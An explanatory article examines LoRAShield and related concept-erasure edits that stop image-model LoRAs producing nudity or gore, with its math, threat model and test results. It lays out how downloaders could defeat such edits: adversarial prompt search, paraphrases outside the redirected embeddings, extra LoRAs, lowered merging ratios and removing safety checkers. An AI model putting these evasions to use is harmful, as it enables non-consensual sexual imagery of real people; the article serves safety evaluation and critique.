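# Do safety edits to LoRA models withstand adversarial prompts and re-prompting?

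## What is a safety edit to a LoRA model, and who might try to get around it?

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small file of weight changes that adapts a large generative model, called the base model, to one person, style or task. It does nothing without the base model. A safety edit is a change to weights meant to stop a model from producing a target concept, which is a chosen kind of harmful output such as nudity or gore. Researchers have made such edits to whole image models since about 2023, mostly calling them concept erasure. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the LoRA file instead. Someone could then share an edited LoRA of her own face, and strangers who download it should be unable to use it to make nude or bloody pictures of her.

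A safety edit is hard to make reliable mainly because a stranger with the model file can reword the request, search for a wording that works, or keep trying until the model produces the image the edit was meant to block.

### From prompt to image

Research on edited LoRAs has mostly dealt with text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors called the text embedding, written c. The model then samples a block of random noise called a latent, which is a compressed stand-in for a picture. At the end of generation, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. The random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture.

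Between the noise and the picture lie a number of denoising steps. At each step t a large network, ε_θ, takes in the current latent z_t, the step number and the text embedding, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The sampler removes some of that predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise ε:

z_{t−1} = (1/√a_t) · [ z_t − (1 − a_t)/√(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ] + σ_t ε

The constants a_t, ā_t and σ_t come from a fixed schedule. The prompt affects the picture only through c, and c enters the network through its cross-attention layers, which compute

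Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from positions in the image, and the layer computes the keys K and values V by multiplying the text embedding by two weight matrices, W_K and W_V. The length of a key vector is d. The layer compares each position's query with the key of every word in the prompt. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. This is how the word "red" in "a red scarf" colours the scarf and not the sky. It is also why Chen and colleagues edit the cross-attention layers.

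### What a LoRA adds

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 0.86 billion parameters, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, a study of model sharing with the same lead author as *LoRAShield*. Retraining all of them to teach the model one face is expensive. A LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a separate correction ΔW, under the restriction that the correction must be the product of two thin matrices:

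ΔW = BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is much smaller than m or n. For example, a matrix with 1,280 rows and 768 columns holds 983,040 numbers. At rank 8, B holds 1,280 × 8 = 10,240 numbers and A holds 8 × 768 = 6,144, for a total of 16,384, or one sixtieth of the full matrix. B and A grow with the rank. Chen and colleagues trained the LoRAs in their experiments at rank 128, where B and A for the same matrix would hold 262,144 numbers, a little over a quarter of the full matrix.

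At run time, the software adds the LoRA's correction, ΔW, to the base model's weights, W₀, to give W₀ + αΔW. The user sets α, the merging ratio, typically between 0 (no effect) and 1. Because the corrections are simply added, a user can combine several LoRAs, such as one for a face and another for a style of lighting, each with its own α. On Civitai, the largest marketplace for such files, each LoRA comes with a recommended α and one or more trigger words, which the user puts in the prompt to produce the face or style the LoRA was trained on.

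LoRAs are popular mostly because their files are small. They often take up between 2 and 200 megabytes, according to *Customization under Fire*, whereas a full image model often exceeds 5 gigabytes. People who share a LoRA don't need to include the base model, because everyone who works with that model already has it. Training a LoRA also takes few resources. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the minimum for a LoRA of a real person at about 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

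### Owner, platform and downloader

*LoRAShield* uses a threat model (an account of who attacks what, and by what means) with three parties. One is the owner, who has trained a LoRA on private pictures, perhaps of herself or of a product she sells, and wants to publish it for ordinary uses such as stylised photographs and advertising. She will have no control over the file once it is published, so she names the concepts she does not want combined with her likeness or style and asks the platform to remove them before release.

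Chen and colleagues assume that the platform is honest. It receives the unedited file, edits it and publishes only the result. For privacy reasons, it never gets the training pictures. It may also receive thousands of uploads in a short period, so it cannot spend long on each. These two constraints shaped the method, which needs no training data and takes about 14 seconds per LoRA.

The downloader can be anyone. They have the full edited LoRA and the public base model, and they control every generation setting: the prompt, the seed, the number of steps, α, and any other LoRAs they add. They are assumed to lack the unedited LoRA and the training data. Chen and colleagues also assume that the downloader wants a good picture that matches the prompt, which matters because some ways around a block spoil the picture.

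The unedited file and the training data, which the downloader lacks in the threat model, look easier to get in practice. The unedited file is out of reach only if nobody obtained a copy before the edit. Photographs of a public figure can be found with a web search, and Hawkins and colleagues found deepfake models of people ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone who cannot get past the block on a LoRA of such a person could train a new one in 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could also generate harmless pictures with the edited LoRA and train a fresh, unedited LoRA on those. They claim that the edit makes misuse harder, and they say outright that it cannot prevent misuse altogether.

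There are also many LoRAs whose owners would never request a safety edit, because they made the LoRA to produce the harmful output. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models built to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were LoRAs, and many had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied the Civitai feature through which users pay others to make content. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, 86 percent of the deepfake requests there involved LoRAs. The LoRAShield scenario instead concerns innocent LoRAs that are later misused.

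Chen and colleagues list four ways in which a downloader might attack the edited file:

- searching for prompts that bring the target concept back;
- adding a second LoRA that supplies what the edit took out (one public LoRA, for example, does nothing except adjust how much clothing a drawn figure wears);
- moving the edited LoRA to a different base model;
- training the edited LoRA further on harmful pictures.

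They test prompts and added LoRAs but set the other two aside because, they argue, both would damage output quality. This seems right for a base model with an incompatible design, but it is less convincing for close variants of the original base model, since *Customization under Fire* describes users who routinely move LoRAs between community variants of the same model. Prompting is the easiest of the four routes because it needs no training, no second file and very little skill.

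### Why the block has to sit in the weights

Most services that generate images rely on filters. A prompt filter rejects requests that contain forbidden words or meanings, and an image checker withholds finished pictures that look explicit. Both are separate programs that run alongside the model. Users cannot reach them on a company's servers, but someone who runs the model at home can delete them. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker will switch off the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues describe filters as often ineffective for open models, because users can run the model locally without restrictions.

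Platforms check the preview images and text uploaded with a LoRA, but they have no tools for examining what its weights can do. Chen and colleagues report that they generated policy-violating images from public LoRAs even on Civitai's own online generator, which Civitai claims prevents them. The appeal of editing the weights is that the change stays in the file when it is downloaded, and the downloader has no separate component to remove.

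A safety edit to a LoRA is meant to block the target concept only in combination with the particular person or style that the LoRA reproduces. It cannot keep a downloader from obtaining nude pictures in general, because it leaves the base model unchanged, and Chen and colleagues found that the mainstream base models on Civitai can produce sexual images with no LoRA at all. A downloader who sets α to zero gets the base model's full range back but loses the owner's face. Intermediate values of α are harder to defend against, because they weaken both the edit and the likeness, and a downloader might find a setting at which the edit fails but the face is still recognizable. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers have a reason to keep α high, since a faint likeness is of little use to them.

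It helps to be equally precise about styles. If an artist's LoRA reproduces her recognisable drawing style, the harm is obscene or hateful pictures that look like her work. Obscene pictures in other styles are a matter for whoever is responsible for the base model.

Developers also make safety edits to language models that use LoRAs. When one of these edits blocks a request, the user sees a written refusal. An edited image model instead produces a different picture, with no notice that the request was blocked.

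### Platform rules and law

The misuse that platforms and legislators have focused on most is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Civitai banned models designed to depict real people in May 2025, partly under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the portrait case in *LoRAShield* now matters mainly on other platforms. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an estimate that about 5,000 deepfake models then moved to Hugging Face. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in 2026 that it still hosted LoRAs for making nude images of politicians. According to the article, sharing such images is illegal in both the United States and the United Kingdom,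 but neither country yet had a ban in force on distributing the tools. The European Union has gone further, and since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Providers need adequate technical safeguards against such output, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). It is unclear whether an edited LoRA would count as such a safeguard, and the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

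### Kinds of request and levels of access

Suppose the platform has edited a LoRA of one man's face so that it no longer produces blood. A plain prompt names the target concept openly, for example by asking for the man with blood on him. A paraphrase asks for the same picture in other natural words, and might describe a wound and a stained shirt. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody chose or computed because it gets blocked output. It can read as ordinary English or as a string of unrelated word fragments, but unlike a paraphrase, it comes from a search for wording that works. Re-prompting is the process of making a picture, looking at it, changing the wording or the seed in response, and trying again. The downloader can use any mix of plain prompts, paraphrases and adversarial prompts.

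How well someone can search for a working prompt depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, such as through a platform's online LoRA generator, they can only submit prompts and see the resulting images. This is enough for a serious attempt. For example, SneakyPrompt, a black-box attack whose published prompts Chen and colleagues use, changes a prompt piece by piece and uses reinforcement learning to guide the changes. With white-box access, the attacker also has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the text embedding would move the output towards the target concept. A black-box attacker has to infer a useful direction from many trials.

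Anyone who downloads an edited LoRA and its base model has white-box access. They can also make as many attempts as their time and hardware allow, since no operator counts the tries or closes the account. Chen and colleagues accept most of this in their threat model, which assumes a technically skilled attacker who is willing to mount adaptive attacks, revising them in response to the edited model under test. A static attack, by contrast, is a fixed set of prompts prepared without access to that model. Static attacks are much easier to run in an experiment, but an edit that withstands them has so far been tested only against a weaker attacker than the one in the threat model.

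## How does an edit to the weights block a concept?

A safety edit changes how a model responds to the words that name a concept. *LoRAShield* edits the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image, and redirects the keys and values for a word such as "nude" towards those of a harmless word. Chen and colleagues adapted this idea from research on whole image models and took much of their design from two 2023 methods.

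### Two edits to whole models

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains a model to move away from a concept and needs only the concept's name. A frozen copy of the model, marked with a star below, predicts the noise in the same half-finished picture twice, once with a prompt c that names the concept and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions points towards the concept. A second copy then trains for 1,000 steps until its own prediction for c matches

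ε*(z_t, t) − η · [ ε*(z_t, c, t) − ε*(z_t, t) ]

where η sets how hard the model steers away. According to Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, many later methods reuse this objective. The result depends on which weights the training may change. Cross-attention weights affect the picture only where the word appears in the prompt, whereas other layers help to draw a thing whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommended editing cross-attention for an artist's named style and the other layers for nudity, which should disappear even when nobody asks for it by name. They also claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. *CRCE* (2025) points out a limit in the objective itself: it targets the named concept and takes no account of related ones.

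Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a formula. Their method, UCE, changes only the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. The editor lists the embeddings c_i to erase (the set E), gives each one a harmless replacement c_i*, called the anchor, and lists further embeddings c_j to preserve (the set P). The new matrix W should minimise

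Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

W = ( Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) · ( Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

The anchor for an artist's name might be "art", and the anchor for nudity is the empty prompt. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together span the whole embedding space, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates UCE with a third term that guarantees this. Computing the new weights takes less than a minute, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the formula applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections.

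### Alignment and preservation

*LoRAShield* keeps UCE's redirection to an anchor but reaches it through a short optimisation, and it edits only the LoRA's correction ΔW. Write ΔŴ for the version under edit, which starts as a copy of ΔW. The alignment loss measures the distance between the edited LoRA's response to the target concept c_t and the original LoRA's response to the anchor c:

L_align = average of Σ_l ‖ f_l(c_t; W₀ + αΔŴ) − f_l(c; W₀ + αΔW) ‖²

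The sum runs over the cross-attention layers l, and f_l stands for layer l's own key and value projections. The average is over several sentences that express the target and the anchor. Suppose the LoRA reproduces one man's face and the target concept is blood. When the alignment loss is low, the word "bloody" yields nearly the same keys and values that the anchor yielded before the edit. The anchor also passes through the LoRA, so the edited model should still reproduce the man's face.

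Minimising this loss alone would damage the LoRA, because nothing would stop the weights from drifting. Chen and colleagues add a preservation loss,

L_pre = ‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖²

and minimise L_align + η · L_pre, where η now sets the balance between blocking the concept and keeping the LoRA as it was. This term needs none of the owner's pictures. It is cruder than UCE's list of concepts to preserve, however, since it penalises every change to the matrix alike. Gandikota and colleagues had criticised an earlier method, TIME, for a term of this kind: it restrains all directions equally, so an edit to one concept can still disturb its neighbours. Their illustration of the risk is an edit meant to make pictures of doctors female, which might also affect teachers.

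### A paraphrase in three dimensions

A small example shows what such a redirection does to a prompt that nobody listed. Real text embeddings consist of many vectors with hundreds of entries each, but take a space with only three directions, at right angles and each of length one. Let e₂ stand for the word "nude" and e₁ for the anchor "clothed". Let e₃ stand for something that nude pictures share with many harmless ones, such as bare skin on a beach. Before the edit, the projection returns every vector unchanged. An edit that sends e₂ to e₁ and preserves e₁ and e₃ produces the matrix

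M = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₁e₂ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ

which is exactly what UCE's formula gives for these instructions. M turns the plain prompt e₂ into e₁, so the block works on the word itself.

Now suppose that a downloader describes the same picture without the word, and that the text encoder places this paraphrase at 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃. Because M is linear, it acts on each part separately:

M(0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃) = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₃

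The edit has replaced the part that resembles the forbidden word. The other part, e₃, passes through unchanged, along with whatever it carries of the target concept. If it carries little, the picture will be harmless. If it carries enough for the later layers to draw a nude body, the block fails even though the edit met its objective. An editor could redirect e₃ too, but that would also change ordinary beach pictures.

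The paraphrase differs from the forbidden word by −0.4e₂ + 0.8e₃, so the distance between them is √0.8, or about 0.89. An edit that also covered every embedding within 0.5 of e₂ would still miss the paraphrase.

### From one word to a ball of embeddings

Chen and colleagues recognise that the two losses together would block only the exact word used in the edit. They assume that all synonyms of a concept lie within some distance γ of one another, and on that basis they treat the target concept as a ball around its embedding:

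B(c_t, γ) = { c′ : ‖c′ − c_t‖₂ ≤ γ }

The subscript 2 marks ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm. Ideally the edit would align every point in the ball with the anchor. Averaging the loss over all those points is impractical, so they minimise the loss at the worst point instead, which can never be lower than the average:

min over ΔŴ of [ max over ĉ in B(c_t, γ) of ‖(W₀ + αΔŴ) ĉ − (W₀ + αΔW) c‖² ]

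The inner maximisation represents an attacker searching for the embedding at which the edit fails most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the LoRA in response.

The assumption about synonyms is useful only if the ball that contains them leaves out harmless prompts, since any finite list of synonyms fits into a large enough ball. In the three-dimensional example, a ball must have a radius of at least 0.89 to contain the paraphrase, and it then also contains 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₁, a prompt mostly about clothing. A single ball may also be the wrong shape. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026), which uses LoRA adapters to erase broad concepts from image models, treats an unsafe concept as several separate clusters that may need different erasure directions. A single fixed edit tends to average over the clusters and miss some of them. Chen and colleagues concede in their appendix that the assumption about synonyms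 is not sound, and say this is why they add synonyms later in the method.

### From the ball to the weights

Finding the worst embedding in the ball takes a good deal of computation at every step. Chen and colleagues avoid it by holding the embedding at c_t and perturbing the weights by a matrix δ_w of limited size:

min over ΔŴ of [ max over ‖δ_w‖ ≤ τ of ‖(W₀ + αΔŴ + δ_w) c_t − (W₀ + αΔW) c‖² ]

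They argue that this version implicitly covers the semantic variation within the ball. To justify dropping the attack on the inputs, they cite, among other works, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). That paper gives the choice little support, because its training procedure first alters the inputs to cause errors and then perturbs the weights on those altered inputs. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations somewhat improved resistance to adversarial inputs, while large ones reduced it. Both papers study image classifiers, so neither settles what happens in a LoRA.

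The following derivation, which is not from Chen and colleagues, shows how large τ would have to be for the claim to hold. M denotes the edited weight matrix W₀ + αΔŴ.

If a paraphrase moves the embedding from c_t to c_t + δ, the projection's output changes by Mδ. Among all shifts of length γ or less, the largest change has length γ · σ_max(M), where σ_max(M) is the greatest factor by which M stretches any vector. A weight perturbation changes the output for c_t by δ_w c_t, whose length is at most τ‖c_t‖. A perturbation of size τ can therefore reproduce the effect of every shift in the ball only if

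τ ≥ γ · σ_max(M) / ‖c_t‖

The condition is also sufficient, because δ_w = (Mδ)c_tᵀ / ‖c_t‖² has exactly the same effect on the output as the shift δ and stays within the limit.

In the three-dimensional example, σ_max(M) is √2 and c_t has length one, so τ must be at least 1.27 to cover a ball of radius 0.9. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.00001, though the two values are not directly comparable because real weights and embeddings have different scales. But if τ were a true limit on the size of δ_w, and M lengthened no vector, their setting would cover only shifts of up to one hundred-thousandth of the length of c_t.

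The published algorithm, however, uses τ as a multiplier rather than a limit. Each of its ten editing steps computes the gradient of the alignment loss and sets δ_w to τ times that gradient, without first scaling it to a fixed length. The optimiser then measures the combined loss at the perturbed weights and updates ΔŴ. For one projection and one target embedding, with v for the anchor's output, the gradient is 2(Mc_t − v)c_tᵀ, which shrinks as the edit improves and is zero when Mc_t = v. The perturbation therefore shrinks towards zero as the edit succeeds on the original word, when only the paraphrases remain to be blocked. The radius γ does not appear in the algorithm. Chen and colleagues call it a fixed, empirical value, and they report no measurement of how much of the ball the weight perturbation covers.

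Raising τ would not solve the problem either. With a true limit on δ_w, the worst case in the weight version works out to

( ‖Mc_t − v‖ + τ‖c_t‖ )²

and M minimises this by sending c_t to v, just as it would without any perturbation. In the example, every matrix that sends e₂ to e₁ is equally good by this measure, no matter what it does to e₃. The embedding version is far more demanding. To send a whole ball to one output, a linear M would have to send every shift δ to zero, and it would then lose e₃ and every other direction, including those that harmless prompts need. A sensible optimiser would settle on a compromise, with a weaker response to e₃ and some harm to beach pictures. Perturbing the weights gives it no reason to do so.

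This argument applies to a single linear projection and a single embedding. *LoRAShield* edits many projections with several embeddings, and the perturbation also gives alignment more weight relative to preservation, so the perturbation may help in practice. But the mathematics does not prove that the perturbation covers the ball, and a claim of robustness to paraphrase would need support from tests.

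### Synonyms and antonyms from a language model

The last part of the objective deals with wordings whose embeddings are too far from c_t to fall within a small ball around it. Chen and colleagues use a language model to generate five synonyms and five antonyms of the target concept (K = 5). For "modern", it might return "contemporary" as a synonym and "archaic" as an antonym. The synonyms' embeddings replace c_t in the loss, and the antonyms' embeddings replace the anchor c. If a concept has no usable antonym, the empty prompt serves as the anchor.

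This addresses the example more directly than a perturbation does. Suppose the paraphrase 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃ is on the list. An edit that sends both it and e₂ to e₁ must satisfy 0.6e₁ + 0.8Me₃ = e₁, which gives Me₃ = 0.5e₁. The paraphrase no longer works, and neither does any other mixture of e₂ and e₃. However, a harmless beach prompt also loses its bare skin and gets "clothed" at half strength instead. The preservation loss penalizes this change, so an actual edit would fall somewhere between fully blocking the paraphrase and leaving the beach prompt intact.

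The protection still depends on what the list contains. The gradient of the alignment loss is a sum of terms, each of which affects the matrix only along one of the listed embeddings. An ordinary gradient step therefore doesn't change the matrix's output for a direction at right angles to all of those embeddings. Adam, the optimiser in *LoRAShield*, rescales the step for each weight separately, so it will cause some change in those directions too. A language model asked for synonyms will mostly supply single words that could replace the original one, and a description of a wound and a stained shirt contains no synonym for "bloody".

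### Back to a small file

*LoRAShield* updates the full matrix ΔŴ instead of its thin factors B and A. Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, so the size of one amplifies or dampens any error in the update to the other. Chen and colleagues found that this made editing the factors unstable. After the edit, ΔŴ may have a higher rank than the LoRA file can hold, so the platform has to reduce it to rank r.

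For this they use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as ΔŴ = USVᵀ. It splits the matrix into simple rank-one components, and the diagonal matrix S lists their strengths, called singular values, from largest to smallest. *LoRAShield* keeps the r strongest components and divides each strength evenly between two new factors:

B̂ = U_r S_r^½ and Â = S_r^½ V_rᵀ

The product B̂Â replaces ΔŴ, and the published file is no larger than the original.

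Discarding the weaker components loses some information. By a standard theorem, no other matrix of rank r is closer to ΔŴ, and the error equals the first singular value left out. Because the unedited ΔW also has rank r, this guarantees only that the error is no larger than the edit itself, ‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖, which would allow the truncation to discard a small edit completely. Chen and colleagues take the theorem to mean that the loss is controllable, but their experiments are better evidence. They saw little effect on performance when they applied the decomposition, and the truncated files did suppress nudity in their tests.

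The whole *LoRAShield* edit takes 14 seconds and about 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory. Chen and colleagues report that ESD takes about 6,100 seconds and 17.8 gigabytes, and UCE about 430 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes. Gandikota and colleagues reported only a minute for computing UCE's new weights, so the two times may cover different amounts of work. *LoRAShield* needs so little time and memory because it takes only ten steps on small matrices.

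Chen and colleagues also adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a newer model with no separate cross-attention layers. Its transformer blocks process text and image together, using embeddings from three text encoders. The adapted loss feeds a random latent into each block along with the text and compares the block's outputs for the target and the anchor. The edit can adjust any LoRA weights in the block, and its requirements rise to nearly 1 gigabyte and 30 seconds. Ziv and Sharif warn that most erasure methods were developed on the older Stable Diffusion design and that their assumptions do not necessarily hold for transformer models like SD3.

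### What remains in the base model

The edit leaves the base weights W₀ untouched, so the matrix that a downloader runs can be written as

W₀ + αΔŴ = (W₀ + αΔW) + α(ΔŴ − ΔW)

The first bracket is the model with the unedited LoRA, and the last term is the safety edit, which shrinks with α.

Suppose in the example that the base model returns e₂ unchanged and the original LoRA adds nothing in that direction. To turn "nude" into "clothed" at α = 1, the edited LoRA has to contribute e₁ − e₂. The e₁ supplies the anchor, and the −e₂ cancels the base model's own response. At a lower ratio the cancellation is incomplete, and the output for the plain prompt is

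αe₁ + (1 − α)e₂

At α = 0.4, 60% of the forbidden direction is restored. The later layers determine whether this produces a nude image, and they respond to a partly restored direction in complicated ways.

The edit therefore offsets the response of one particular set of base weights. If a second LoRA has its own response to "nude", it adds that response to the sum, and the edit contains nothing to cancel it. Likewise, if a different base model responds to e₂ more strongly than the original did, the excess remains.

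### Steering away or destroying

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could stop a model from producing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the picture, and the model may still be able to draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce the concept even without a prompt, and may remove the concept altogether.

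If an edit works by avoidance, it should block wordings that the model treats much like the ones in the edit, but not wordings that lead the model to the same picture in a different way. If the edit has destroyed the model's ability to produce the concept, no rewording should bring it back. Destroying that ability also tends to damage related and even unrelated concepts.

Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. In one test, which used no adversarial prompt, the unedited model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model completed the picture. With UCE, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 42.7 percent of the finished pictures, compared with 4.4 percent when the edited model started from an ordinary prompt. With gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, the rate was only 1.1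 percent. Because the unfinished picture already contains traces of the concept, the difference between the methods is more informative than either rate. Gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2 percent of its pictures, compared with 75.0 percent of UCE's.

ESD also behaved like avoidance. Even the version that edits layers outside cross-attention, and so should not depend on the prompt's wording, let the concept return in 32.5 percent of the completed pictures. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing erasure methods steer around a concept and leave it in the model. They do not treat the division between avoidance and removal as absolute, because one method resisted their searches for an input that would reveal the concept but still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when they masked part of the painting.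 They also did not test nudity or violence, which may behave differently from concepts such as a church or a golf ball.

They did not examine edited LoRAs, but the location of an edit explains much of how it blocks a concept. Editing a LoRA cannot remove a concept that the base model holds in its own weights. *LoRAShield* can only steer generation away from the concept, and it does so through cross-attention. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, the ESD paper, considered cross-attention edits suitable for named styles but too dependent on wording for nudity. The base model can still draw the nude body, the LoRA can still draw the face, and the edit blocks the combination only for prompts whose embeddings it redirects far enough.

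## What have tests of an edited image LoRA shown?

Almost all the measurements on edited image LoRAs come from Chen and colleagues, who designed the redirection method. They show convincingly that the edit suppresses nudity when someone asks for it openly. Their evidence on attempts to get around the edit is much more limited, mainly because they took all their adversarial prompts from earlier work on other systems.

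### Four LoRAs on three base models

Chen and colleagues trained four LoRAs. Two imitate a style, 3D rendering for "3DM" and pixel graphics for "pixelart". The other two reproduce a subject. "Cat" draws a cat in various outfits, and "trump" draws Donald Trump, whose face it learned from pictures generated by another LoRA. They ran each LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular community variants, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, for a total of 12 settings. For each setting, they used a language model to write 50 prompts containing the LoRA's trigger word, then generated ten pictures from each prompt with different seeds, or 500 pictures per setting. The merging ratio α was 1 except in tests of the ratio itself.

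The target concept was "nude" for the two styles and "bloody" for the cat and Trump, so none of the reported scores covers nude pictures of real people, the misuse that worries platforms and legislators most. The closest evidence is a case study of a celebrity-portrait LoRA from Civitai. Chen and colleagues generated explicit pictures with the original file, then edited it and ran the same prompt again, which produced no explicit content. They show a few example pictures and give no success rate.

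They also did not use a blood detector, relying instead on a general measure of similarity between images and text, which is a poor substitute. *GEM* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from a newer type of image model, follows earlier work in scoring gore with a purpose-built classifier called Q16, so a more direct test was possible.

### Nudity before and after the edit

For the two style LoRAs, Chen and colleagues report a nudity score on which lower is better:

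| Base model | LoRA | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3DM | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | pixelart | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 3DM | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| DreamShaper | pixelart | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 3DM | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Realistic Vision | pixelart | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The score fell sharply in all six settings, from an average of 0.58 to 0.08. The edit worked best with the 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper, and Chen and colleagues used that combination for all their later robustness tests. The same LoRA on Realistic Vision still scored more than six times as high after the edit, so the later results may well overstate the method's robustness.

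Chen and colleagues never define the score, so it is harder to say what it counts. It comes from notAI.tech's *NudeNet*, an open-source detector that lists the body parts it finds in a picture, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Its 18 labels include faces and covered body parts. To get a single number from such lists, a researcher has to choose which labels to include, what confidence to require, and whether to count pictures or body parts. One sample output in the documentation lists a face, a belly, an armpit, two breasts and genitals. That picture could count as one nude picture, three exposed sexual parts, or five exposed parts of any kind, not counting the face.

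Chen and colleagues say they follow *SafeGen* (2024), which edits a whole image model to suppress nudity. *SafeGen* reports a removal rate, which is how far the number of exposed body parts falls compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. A higher rate is better and the unprotected model is the baseline, so the score in the table must be something else. Papers that do state a rule use different ones. *GEM* gives the share of pictures with at least one detection above 0.6, whereas *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.50.

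The score is most likely the share of pictures that the detector flagged. If so, the edit cut the number of flagged 3DM pictures on DreamShaper from about 315 in 500 to about 10, and left about 65 on Realistic Vision. But because the score lies between 0 and 1, it could also be an average confidence or an average number of body parts. Edited and unedited LoRAs can still be compared with each other if both were scored by the same rule, but their scores can't be compared with another paper's numbers.

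Chen and colleagues also looked at flagged pictures from the edited LoRAs and found that many were not nude, though they don't say how many. They don't report checking for nude pictures that the detector missed, so the score could be too high or too low.

### Prompts that avoid the erased word

The closest the evaluation comes to a paraphrase test uses CLIP, a model that can measure how closely a picture matches a piece of text. Chen and colleagues use it to compute two scores that compare pictures with the target concept. The Concept Removal Score covers pictures from prompts that contain the erased word. The In-domain Retain Score covers pictures from prompts that express the concept in other words. Lower is better for both.

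The averages below, worked out from their published figures, cover six settings for each concept:

| Target concept | Prompts | Unedited | Edited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nude | with the word | 19.7 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| nude | without the word | 15.7 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| bloody | with the word | 14.4 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| bloody | without the word | 13.6 | 12.2 | 1.4 |

Across the 12 settings, the score fell by 3.5 points on prompts with the erased word and by 2.1 points on prompts without it. Both scores fell in every setting, so the edit evidently does more than block one exact word.

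Prompts that avoided the word scored lower than prompts that used it, both before the edit (14.7 on average, against 17.0) and after it (12.5 against 13.5). Their score fell about 60 percent as much, but this doesn't mean the block is 60 percent as strong on other wordings, because there was less of the concept to remove to begin with. Chen and colleagues don't report what a picture with no trace of the concept scores, so we can't work out how much of it was left in either group.

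CLIP is also an imprecise measure here because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it is not sensitive to local changes in a picture. Their results support this. The edited 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper had a CLIP score of 15.53 and a nudity score of 0.02. When they combined the unedited version with a LoRA for traditional Chinese clothing, the CLIP score was slightly lower, at 15.11, but the nudity score was five times as high.

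Averages also hide the cases that matter most to an attacker. A mean fall of two points could come from every picture losing a little of the concept, or from most pictures losing all of it while a few lose nothing. In the second case, an attacker could discard the failures and keep the pictures that still show the concept. A nudity score for the prompts that avoid the word would help to separate the two cases, but there isn't one. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether any of the synonyms used in the edit appear in the test prompts. If some do, the test partly measures wordings that the edit already covered.

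### What happens to ordinary pictures

An edit could score perfectly on nudity tests by ruining the LoRA, so Chen and colleagues also tested harmless prompts. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell by only 0.07 points on average and by 0.56 at most. They then compared pictures from the edited and original LoRAs using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. The edit produced differences of 0.29 to 0.41, less than the 0.54 to 0.67 produced by changing the seeds on the unedited LoRA.

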